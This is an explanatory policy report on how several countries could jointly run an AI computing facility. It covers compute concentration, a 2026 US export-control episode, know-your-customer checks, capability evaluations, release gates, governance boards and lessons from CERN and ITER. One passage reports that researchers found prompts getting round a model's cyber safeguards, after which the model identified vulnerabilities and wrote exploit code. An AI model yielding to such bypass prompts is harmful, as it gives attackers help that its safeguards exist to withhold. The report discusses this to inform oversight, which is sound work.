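# Safety rules for AI computing facilities shared by several countries

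## What a shared AI computing facility is and what its safety rules must cover

A shared AI computing facility is a data centre, or a set of linked data centres, that several countries pay for and govern together. The countries divide the computing time among their universities, companies and public bodies. Governments have shared large scientific machines in this way for decades. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, runs particle accelerators that its member states have financed jointly since 1954. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. The European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together through a joint undertaking called EuroHPC and share the time on them. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want to use the same arrangement for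 artificial intelligence.

A shared AI computing facility poses different hazards from a particle accelerator. An accelerator mainly endangers the people close to it, and it produces data about physics. An AI facility can produce a model that helps its holder break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and the finished model is a file that fits on a few disks. The same chips may be working on a weather forecast an hour later. Safety rules for the building and its staff are therefore only a small part of what such a facility needs. The harder rules concern the people who request machine time, the work they run and the models they take away.

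### Chips, training and machine time

*AI chips*, a set of data pages from the research group Epoch AI, defines AI chips as specialised hardware for training and running advanced models. These chips, which engineers also call accelerators, are good at doing huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. In training, the developer feeds the model text, images or other data, and the chips repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's output. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Inference is the use of the finished model. A person or a program sends a request, and the chips calculate an answer without changing the weights. A single answer takes very little computing power, though a popular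 model may use more on answers over its lifetime than its training took. The distinction matters for safety because training can create an ability that nobody has yet examined, while inference uses an existing ability, possibly in thousands of copies of the model at once.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model on other machines and train away its safeguards. Some developers publish "open weights", which anyone can download, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

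Facilities measure machine time in accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one chip working for one hour. Because newer chips do more work in an hour than older ones, analysts convert capacity into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used NVIDIA chip. Epoch AI bases the conversion on each chip's highest rate of 8-bit operations, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The group warns that a chip's real usefulness depends on the task. A chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory may perform worse than its rating suggests.

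The total number of FLOP in a training run is a rough guide to how capable the model may be, and regulators like it because they can estimate it before the run begins. However, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the Stanford University institute HAI, describes how OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers closed the gap by selecting and cleaning the training data. A facility that looked only at the size of a request would therefore approve some capable models without scrutiny.

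### Where the computing power is

Most countries have little of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries.

Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This figure is close to the earlier 72 per cent only by coincidence, because an American company's data centre in Finland counts towards American firms' share of ownership but Finland's share of location. Chip supply is even more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI, NVIDIA's chips account for over 60 per cent of total computing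 power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. They know of no major concentration of AI chips operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

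Governments outside the United States have begun to spend on AI computing. Projects that they support in their national interest, which NVIDIA calls "sovereign AI", made up around 15 per cent of the company's AI sales in 2025. But companies appear to own most of these projects, as Epoch AI points out, so the purchases have put few chips under the direct control of a state, let alone of several states together.

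### The cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could use this position. On 9 June Anthropic, an American company, released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either version, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone, including Americans.

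A report by researchers at Amazon triggered the order. They had found prompts that got round Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed how much this mattered. It tried the same tasks on older and weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, Anthropic also complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

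Anthropic was an interested party. Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence services exploiting the models had a factual basis, but doubts the reach of the order. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had said that remote use of software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

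The restrictions ended before any of this could be settled in law. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the rules on Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. According to Bove (2026) in *Fortune*, the Commerce Secretary said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations but was still working with the government on access for international partners.

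Accounts differ on how far the pressure extended to other companies. Winter-Levy writes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that the government barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed developer that limited a launch to trusted partners at the government's request. If both accounts refer to the same launch, "barred" is probably too strong, though a request made two weeks after a compulsory order is hard to refuse.

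The supply of chips can be interrupted in the same way. In November 2026 NVIDIA told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with new American rules, according to *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), seldon.report's digest of a *Financial Times* story. The rules give cloud providers 90 days to obtain licences, which require them to prove that none of their end users is a restricted party.

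### Why countries consider pooling

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four options for governments that want to be less exposed: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two leading powers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several sources. A shared facility is one way to share sovereignty.

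The main argument for a shared facility is scale. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that five American companies will together make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, while national projects are "measured in the low billions". No coalition could match that spending, but countries that combine their budgets could afford large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing that none could manage alone. Each could still build its own applications on the common base. The European Union's planned AI gigafactories, for which it opened a tender in July 2026, are based on similar reasoning.

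One good objection is that a pool that buys American chips stays within reach of American law. Brookings concedes this about Noetra, a Japanese project that plans a cluster of about 27,500 NVIDIA chips. Washington could respond to a coalition by attaching licence conditions to such chips. Another is that Chinese developers give away open-weight models that come close to the best, which weakens the case for spending public money on another general-purpose model. Winter-Levy argues that the choice depends on two unknowns, the speed of progress and the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives, and finds that controlling some indispensable part of the supply chain is valuable in almost every combination of the two.

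A shared facility also would not have given anyone access to Fable 5 in June. It supplies computing time, and its members would still have needed their own model, or one with open weights, to run on it. Pooling gives members a fallback and some bargaining power. Both depend partly on good safety rules, because a facility whose operators cannot identify who uses its chips may struggle to get a licence for the next delivery.

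### The parties and the main safety instruments

Four kinds of party are involved in any such facility. The members are the states, or bodies such as the European Union, that fund the facility and vote on its rules. The host state is the country where the machines are located. It is usually a member too, but it has powers the others lack because its courts and police have authority over the building and its grid supplies the electricity. The operator is the organisation that runs the machines from day to day and sees most of what happens on them. The users are the research groups, companies and agencies that receive machine time. The interests of these parties can easily diverge. For example, a member may want its national AI company to get time quickly, while the other members want to know what the company will do with the model.

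A know-your-customer check establishes who a user is, who controls that user and what the computing time is for. Banks developed the practice to combat money laundering. Without such a check in the June episode, Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so an order aimed at some users cut off all of them. An operator with verified records can suspend one laboratory while the others keep working.

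A capability evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as giving serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testers may set the model realistic tasks and measure how far it gets. They also need to compare it with other models, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. A model's ability to find a software flaw is less alarming if weaker models already in public use can find the same flaw.

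A gate is a point at which work may continue only if it meets stated safety conditions. Members might place one before a large training run starts and another before the weights leave the facility. The safety authority is the body with the power to keep a gate closed. In June the Commerce Department in effect closed a gate that had no written conditions, and Anthropic later observed that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards. The company did not object to the power itself, and had argued on 12 June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Members of a shared facility can agree on such a process before a dispute arises.

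Suppose a university asks for two million accelerator-hours to train a model for drug discovery. The operator verifies the university and the people behind the project, then places the request in a risk tier, a class of requests that all face the same checks. The request may go in a demanding tier because it involves biology, even though the run is small. When training ends, evaluators test whether the model gives dangerous help with pathogens, and the safety authority decides whether the university may take the weights out of the facility. A failure early in this sequence undermines the later checks. For example, evaluating the finished model is of little use if the university was a front for someone who has already copied the weights.

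### An example pool

A hypothetical example puts numbers on such decisions. Six countries, A to F, build a facility with a capacity of 40,000 H100-equivalents. The chips are available for about 85 per cent of the 8,760 hours in a year, with the rest lost to maintenance and faults. This gives 40,000 × 8,760 × 0.85, or about 300 million, usable accelerator-hours a year. If the members divided machine time in proportion to their payments, they would receive the following amounts.

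| Member | Share of the cost | Accelerator-hours a year | Share of capacity, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90 million | 12,000 |
| B | 25% | 75 million | 10,000 |
| C | 20% | 60 million | 8,000 |
| D | 10% | 30 million | 4,000 |
| E | 10% | 30 million | 4,000 |
| F | 5% | 15 million | 2,000 |

The pool is modest by commercial standards. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and the pool's 40,000 are about 0.2 per cent of that. The largest single site had twice the pool's capacity in August 2024. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then, reaching 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. The members would also have to keep buying chips to maintain their share of the world's capacity, since the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every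 nine months.

It is still large enough to need serious rules. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, and a well-run training job might sustain 40 per cent of that. One accelerator-hour yields 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds, or roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million accelerator-hours, which is nearly all of B's yearly share, or twelve weeks on the entire machine. Even F, with 5 per cent, could use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a training run in a year. OpenAI probably used a similar amount to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

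## Deciding what the facility is for

Members should settle the facility's purpose before they write its safety rules, because the purpose determines which hazards the rules have to cover. Calling the project a "CERN for AI" does not settle it, because people have used the phrase for a computing service for university scientists, for a European rival to the American AI companies, and for a single worldwide project to build machines more intelligent than people. The International Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* describes earlier proposals as narrowly focused on AI in science and academia, and urges the European Union to build world-leading models instead. Four purposes cover most proposals: research on AI safety only, trustworthy models for public use, models at the frontier (the most capable that anyone can build), and general machine time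 for researchers and firms.

### Four purposes and their hazards

A facility devoted to AI safety would study how models behave, how to test them and how to keep them under human control. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that an international research body has the best chance of detecting AI's risks. Such a body would still need a lot of computing power. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues note in *CERN for AI* that further progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seems to require it. The work also involves dangerous material, because researchers may have to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and a paper explaining how a safeguard fails also shows readers how to defeat it. The most important checks are therefore tight security, vetting of researchers, and review of sensitive findings before publication.

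Members would also have to stop this purpose from expanding. A researcher who wants to know how large models behave has a good reason to train one, and the same chips can be used for both studying and training models. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes an intentional shift in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (December 2024). Participants would first use part of their computing power for automated safety research and later move it to making AI more capable. Members who do not want this shift could cap the size of any new model and require a vote to raise the cap.

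Models for public use might answer citizens' questions about benefits or help hospitals read scans. They need not be the most capable in the world, but many people will depend on them, so even one faulty answer in a thousand matters. Evaluators would have to test how reliably the models perform these tasks as well as look for dangerous capabilities, and the facility would need to watch for faults and misuse after release. Access could depend on how dangerous each model is. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting anyone download the safer models and licensing riskier ones to approved firms. The riskiest would stay on the facility's own machines, and customers could only send them requests.

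Training can create unexpected abilities, so checks on frontier models have to begin before the run and continue during it. Security must also be good enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. The costs are much higher too. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project that a leading training run will rise in cost from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030. The six-country pool could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year if it did nothing else, so that run would take well over 400 years. A pool of this size could reach the frontier only with much better methods. Its users could still do harm without reaching the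 frontier, for example by training an open-weight model further on data about pathogens.

Europe's shared supercomputers already offer general machine time. The computer scientist Pierre Baldi wants academic AI research to have infrastructure comparable to CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and estimates that university clusters costing $10–100 million would be too small by a factor of at least a hundred. When a facility offers general machine time, its users decide what to build, so the operator has to know who they are, sort their requests by risk and check that the work matches the request. The operator also needs a contract that lets evaluators examine a risky model before the user takes it away. Without one, it may have no right to look at a model that belongs to the user.

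Many facilities would combine several purposes, and the security that suits one would hamper another. Juijn and colleagues propose two security tiers, based on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Open research would have level 1 or 2, enough to stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals. Advanced models and sensitive information would have level 3 or 4, which should stop criminal syndicates and, at the higher level, most routine operations by the best state hackers. In the later plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, the facility's own managers assign each programme to a tier. Managers whose programme is running late would have a reason to choose the less restrictive tier, so members may prefer that someone else decide.

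### What the main proposals would build

The think tank behind both plans, now called the Centre for Future Generations, has drawn up a budget for its "CERN for AI". Juijn and colleagues put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, with a central estimate of €31.5 billion. About €24.5 billion of that would pay for 200,000 NVIDIA GB200 units, each containing two AI chips, and their networks and buildings. A staff of 3,000 would cost €4.5 billion, energy €1.5 billion, and other running costs, including maintenance and governance, €1 billion. The budget has no separate line for testing models, although the plan includes a unit to assess AI risks and report them to governments.

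These 2024 figures are now dated. The European plan's 200,000 units amount to roughly a million H100-equivalents, 25 times the six-country pool, and Juijn and colleagues expected them to be competitive with the leading companies by 2026. If the world's largest site has kept growing at its earlier rate, it now has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The European plan would spread its million over as many as five campuses.

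Petropoulos and colleagues add a governance structure. A board of political representatives, one from each member country, would make major decisions by supermajority, with votes partly weighted by investment. They chose politicians over scientists because they expect governments to seek influence anyway, and prefer them to do so openly. Managers would handle the facility's day-to-day running. Two boards of independent experts would advise. One of them would make recommendations on enlarging programmes and releasing models, help write a safety framework, and audit how well the facility follows it. The framework would link stricter security and release rules to what a model can do. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security work.

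The experts in this design can advise against a release but cannot stop it. The politicians who approve releases represent the governments that paid for the model, and those governments may also need the income. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that selling access to the riskiest models could bring in more than the research programmes cost. A board that needs the income might overrule a warning, so members who want an effective safety authority would have to give the experts more than an advisory role.

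Abecassis and colleagues make a broader case for pooling and say much less about safety rules. The 29 authors come from institutions including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Quebec AI institute Mila and the Paris Peace Forum. They address "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing capacity but too little to stay at the frontier alone. They argue that without pooling, these countries must either depend on American or Chinese systems or limit their use of them and fall behind. The proposed partnership would have a few core facilities, share costs and benefits in proportion to contributions, and let managers act without long searches for consensus. It would bet on promising research that does not require matching American spending. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries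 other than the United States and China, and hope that a commitment to responsible development would attract some of them. They set no tests or gates, and leave the founding members to decide whether to license models, host them centrally or publish them.

Belfield proposes a US-led public-private partnership. He estimates that a frontier cluster in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. A pilot project would produce one frontier model, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after training. If the pilot succeeded, the partners would build a larger cluster, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership. Allies would contribute money, chips and researchers, but Belfield thinks the US government would probably consult them and then decide alone.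 Their main protection would be the right to withdraw. But he expects the clusters to be in the United States, so a country that withdrew would leave the machines behind, and the US government could cut off that country's access as abruptly as it cut off access to Fable 5.

Two other proposals go further towards a single worldwide project. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its signatories would ban such work everywhere else but still allow specialised AI systems. The three researchers did not try to show that governments would agree to the ban or to explain how governments would enforce it.

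Brundage would instead start with a small coalition of companies and countries and expand it gradually. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then offer 3 per cent. He puts security first, and wants it at level 5 on the RAND scale, which should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Next the partners would do safety research together, test one another's models and agree how much risk to accept. He asks, for example, whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be tolerable for the next advance. They would pool their efforts to build much more capable AI only after these steps, and would distribute weaker versions of it around the world. He admits that the steps would overlap in practice and that he is unsure this is the right plan.

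### Whether pooling makes AI safer

Much of the safety case for pooling concerns competition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a race between the United States and China would encourage secrecy and leave less time and money for safety research. The least cautious competitor could then decide the outcome for everyone. Brundage adds that a good security engineer or safety researcher now helps only one of the rival developers. A merged project with a long lead could share their work and slow down when it found a problem.

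This argument works only if the shared facility replaces existing developers. MAGIC would replace them by law, and Belfield's and Brundage's projects would do so gradually. A facility run by middle powers would not replace them, and the six-country pool is too small to make any company in California or Hangzhou slow down. Pooling could still prevent a smaller race among the six members, who might otherwise each build a national project.

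Common rules are a more modest benefit, but even a small pool can provide them. If countries A and F run separate centres, a laboratory that fails A's checks can apply to F. In a shared facility, both applications would face the same checks. The benefit shrinks if members keep large national centres with weaker rules, so they would need to apply the common rules there too, or at least tell one another which applicants they have refused.

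Oversight by several governments may be the best argument for a pool of this kind. Belfield points out that participants in a joint project have to tell one another when a training run will start, how long it will last, and what data and how much computing power it will use. A single leader would find it harder to hide a run or make a reckless decision. He ranks an allied project ahead of private and national ones for safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but behind a national project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, since nobody has run such a project, and he presents them as a contribution to the debate.

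Sharing information also creates more opportunities to steal it. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who passed secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. Members with different interests can also make it harder to withhold a model. Abecassis and colleagues see this as an advantage, because one country could not easily deny the technology to the rest. But pressure from members for access becomes a hazard when evaluators have found that a model gives serious help with biological weapons.

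Critics object that a shared facility that aims to develop frontier AI would be just another frontier developer. Juijn and colleagues reply that frontier companies mostly copy one another, while a public project could support three to ten programmes on neglected approaches, including systems with mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour. Petropoulos and colleagues hope that the facility's safety framework would set an example for the companies. Abecassis and colleagues add that a partnership without shareholders need not chase short-term profit, and that its members would have more influence over international rules.

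These replies are convincing for a facility that keeps to neglected research, but weaker for one that tries to catch up. Juijn and colleagues also want large commercial models, and Abecassis and colleagues hope to "track or even surpass the AI frontier". A public project that has spent billions and is still behind has much the same reason to hurry as a company in that position, and ministers may want results before an election.

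Another objection is that the project would take money and people away from regulation. Juijn and colleagues assume an average staff cost of €500,000 a year. Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has struggled to attract leading technical staff. A facility spending that much per person could easily hire the people regulators need. Supporters of the facility answer that regulation alone cannot make AI reliable, because nobody yet knows how to make it so, and that good researchers would come from abroad. Members could reduce the conflict by reserving part of the budget for independent oversight. One per cent of €31.5 billion is €315 million, enough to employ about 210 people for three years at €500,000 each a year.

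Supporters of an international treaty want governments to agree first on what no developer may do, and then to create an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They think the main thing missing is enforcement, which more research will not provide. They also argue that the kind of shared facility governments are likely to build would be one more laboratory trying to catch up, and that merging all the leading developers might reduce the danger but is politically unrealistic.

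Belfield proposes building both the agency and the allied partnership. The agency would grow out of the government institutes that already test AI models, beginning with joint evaluations and moving on to agreed safeguards and trial inspections of data centres. It would oversee the partnership, which could later become the main place for rival powers to monitor one another's work. The nuclear precedent does not settle which should come first, since CERN is three years older than the IAEA. Middle powers also have a practical reason not to wait for an inspection agency, which would miss most of the world's computing power without the United States and China, whereas six countries can impose rules on their own machines immediately. Those rules would cover very little of the world's AI, but they would let inspectors practise on those machines.

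Rendall and colleagues doubt that a worldwide monopoly would fare better than the 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy. The best known, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. Brundage accepts that his project could fail in the same way, but argues that AI differs in that it began in private companies rather than a military programme. He also considers its supply chain easier to control, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes an essential machine for producing the best chips. Rendall and colleagues are more hopeful about joint safety research, which they think might succeed even if everything else fails. No country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. For a similar reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Of the four purposes, safety research therefore has the strongest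 claim to reduce risk, provided the facility keeps its dangerous models secure.

### How far the comparison with CERN goes

According to Chatham House, governments founded CERN to pool expertise and resources for fundamental research too large for any single country. The obvious objection to using CERN as a model for a shared AI facility is that CERN does open basic physics, while AI models are commercial products and dual-use, meaning they can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. CERN's members can publish a particle measurement without giving away a product, and they have no commercial rivals who might reach the result first.

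Abecassis and colleagues concede much of this. They find no direct precedent for multinational frontier AI development, and say CERN and similar projects would need significant changes to move fast enough. They also note that frontier AI depends mainly on trade secrets and much less on patents. Members would therefore have to share methods their own companies want to keep secret, and agree on who may use them outside the facility.

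Supporters can still learn from how CERN works. Brundage takes from it the idea that several countries can put their equipment in one place without giving one of them control. Belfield is interested in how CERN grew, with its members approving each larger accelerator separately. Members of an AI facility could likewise refuse to pay for a new cluster until the existing one had met its safety conditions. The comparison fits best when the facility provides computing time for open science, and worst when it builds frontier models whose weights and methods must stay secret.

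The table gives the main checks for each purpose. A facility with several purposes would need the checks for all of them.

| Purpose | Before work starts | While it runs | Before results leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | Vetting of researchers; cap on the size of new models | Isolated machines for models without safeguards | Review of sensitive findings; weights stay inside |
| Trustworthy models for public use | Agreed uses and limits on errors | Reliability tests at planned stages | Capability evaluation; plan for monitoring after release |
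| Frontier models | Written risk assessment; security against state attackers | Repeated capability evaluations, with power to pause the run | Decision by an independent safety authority |
| General machine time | Know-your-customer check; risk tier | Checks that the work matches the request | Capability evaluation of models in the higher risk tiers |

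## Choosing the legal form, the host and the votes

Once the members have agreed on a purpose, they need a founding document to settle who belongs, who pays and who can change the rules. They can choose among four legal forms. A treaty can create an international organisation to which members contribute money, as at CERN, or mostly equipment, as at ITER. European countries can use a joint undertaking such as EuroHPC, a body that the European Union creates by regulation to run a shared research programme. The founders can also form a company or sign a contract that binds only themselves.

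A treaty is usually the slowest legal form to set up. CERN's treaty opened for signature in July 1953 and took effect in September 1954, after Switzerland and six other states had ratified it. ITER's seven parties saved time by agreeing to follow their treaty provisionally from the day they signed, as far as their own laws allowed. Founders who want to start quickly may prefer a company, which needs no ratification.

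### Who may join and who pays

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a new state needs the approval of every existing member. Members contribute money, and a council of all the members sets their shares every three years, based on average national income over the latest three years with available figures. The council can cap the largest share and reduce the bill for a poorer country. A state that joins late also pays towards equipment the others have already bought, which lowers the other members' bills. An AI facility would have to adjust this rule, since a country joining in the fourth year should not pay full price for chips that will soon be retired.

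The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, founded ITER and requires unanimity to admit a member. Each member has a Domestic Agency, which orders components and delivers them to the site in France. Members also contribute some cash and lend staff. Europe, as host, bears almost half of the construction cost, and the other six members share the rest equally, according to the ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024).

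The 2021 EuroHPC regulation opens membership only to EU countries and countries associated with certain EU programmes. Admitting a new country requires the votes of the European Commission, which represents the EU, and of at least half the participating states. The EU contributes up to €3.08 billion if the participating states at least match it, and industry associations must contribute another €900 million. For the largest machines, the EU covers up to half the cost of buying and running them, and the host country or a group of countries covers the rest.

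Such a group is called a hosting consortium. It operates inside a larger legal structure, but its members agree by contract how to divide their part of the machine time. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended the EuroHPC rules in January, and Open Future's summary, *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), describes a majority-ownership rule for the consortia that will build AI gigafactories. In an ordinary company, the owners raise money by selling shares, and votes normally come with the shares. This creates a safety risk because an owner may sell to someone the others would not have admitted. EuroHPC members may not transfer their membership without the governing board's agreement, and a company's founders would need a similar clause.

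### What payment in kind did to ITER

Governments like to pay in kind because they can spend the money on their own manufacturers, who learn to make advanced components. At ITER, this means the Director-General has to assemble the reactor and answer for its safety without controlling the contracts for most of the parts, which the seven Domestic Agencies hold.

In December 2013 ITER's then Director-General, Motojima (2013), asked its council for more authority and called for central management of construction. He had an interest in blaming the project's structure, because outside assessors had criticised its leadership as "weak". But the assessors also found that staff at the central organisation did not think their own success depended on that of the agencies, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. In February 2014 the council approved reforms in response to every recommendation,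 according to the ITER Organization. Motojima's successor, who had no such record to defend, also wrote in the *2014 ITER Annual Report* that the complex in-kind system required a new organisation. A 2016 review praised substantial progress but found that trust between the central organisation and the agencies "is still not deep", according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*.

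ITER's costs rose sharply over the same years. Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER* puts the original estimate for the whole project at €5 billion. In 2005 the United States expected to complete its share in 2013 for $1.122 billion. By 2014 the estimate was $3.915 billion, with completion in 2032, according to AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program*. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Energy Department could not set a reliable budget, partly because its estimates depended on an unreliable international schedule. In October 2025 the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, after an increase of €4.2 billion, according to Feore (2026) in *Brussels bets on fusion power*. These figures may use different price years and cover different phases, so the growth is hard to measure exactly. In 2024 the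 present Director-General told journalists that the latest delay would cost an extra €5 billion, but he would not give a total, citing the complexity of in-kind funding, Physics World reported.

ITER's 2024 schedule replaced a 2016 plan that the organization had known for several years it could not meet. Its managers dropped a brief, low-energy test planned for 2025 and chose to start research in 2034 with a more complete machine. They delayed full magnetic energy from 2033 to 2036, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel mixture for ITER's main fusion experiments, from 2035 to 2039.

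The ITER Organization attributes the delays to the pandemic, the difficulty of making unprecedented components, quality problems that led to repairs, and optimistic planning. It does not single out payment in kind. There is therefore stronger evidence that payment in kind weakened management and obscured costs than that it caused most of the delay. ITER has also improved while keeping the system. By July 2026 engineers had installed the sixth of the reactor core's nine sections, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

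### Paying for chips that age quickly

AI chips lose much of their value if they arrive late, unlike fusion magnets, which ITER would still need after a three-year delay. Suppose country C in the example pool contributed its share in chips and delivered its 8,000 H100-equivalents three years late. The pool would lose 180 million accelerator-hours. If worldwide quarterly sales of AI computing power kept growing at their recent rate, they would have doubled four times by then, so C's delivery would be a sixteenth as large, relative to new supply, as it would have been on time.

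Separate purchases would also make the facility harder to supervise. Six agencies might buy six kinds of chip, and the operator would need monitoring tools and security updates for each. A mixed collection would also be less useful for large training runs, which work best on identical chips with fast connections between them.

Members should therefore pay for chips in cash and let the operator buy them. Payment in kind is better suited to land, buildings and power lines, which last for decades. But central buying makes the whole pool depend on the operator's choice of supplier, so members may want a second kind of chip in a separate cluster.

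They also need a steady budget for replacements. If chips last five years, the pool must replace a fifth of them, or 8,000 H100-equivalents, every year to maintain its capacity. Country F's share of that is 400, hardly enough to justify its own purchasing agency. EuroHPC's rules also provide for ageing machines, but on a slower schedule. The governing board can sell, transfer or retire one of the largest machines after five years. A host can upgrade a machine only once, and the upgrade can cost no more than 30 per cent of the machine's original purchase cost.

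The vote on the budget matters too. CERN's council adopts its budget by two-thirds of the members present and voting. ITER's council needs unanimity for the total budget of each phase, but not for the annual budgets within it. If every member of the pool had to approve buying new chips, F could withhold its approval until the others relaxed a safety rule. A member that paid late could also delay the purchase. CERN suspends a member's vote only when its debts exceed its dues for the current and previous years combined, which would be a long wait for a pool that needs the money for chips. EuroHPC suspends a defaulting member's vote until it pays.

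### What the host gains and owes

The council cannot remove the host state's power over the site by a vote. A company there has to obey the host's lawful orders, as Anthropic had to obey the US Commerce Department in June. An international organisation with immunity from national law has grounds to refuse some of these orders.

The CERN Convention leaves the details of immunity to separate agreements, in which each member grants "such privileges and immunities, if any", as the parties consider necessary. ITER's members all grant the organisation, its property and its staff the immunities they need to do their work. EuroHPC and its own staff have the same immunities as other EU bodies, but the people who run its supercomputers are usually not covered because they work for a hosting entity, an institution in the host country. A hosting agreement sets out their duties, and the EU's Court of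 Justice has jurisdiction over it.

Full immunity would be dangerous because nobody outside the facility could enforce ordinary safety law. The ITER Agreement avoids this by requiring ITER to obey French law on nuclear safety, licensing, the environment and protection against malicious acts, despite its immunities. ITER's council must also waive immunity where immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation's interests. An AI facility could likewise accept the host's laws on fire, electricity and computer security while keeping its model weights and user records immune from seizure. The host's police would still need a way to investigate crimes, such as requesting specific records from the safety authority.

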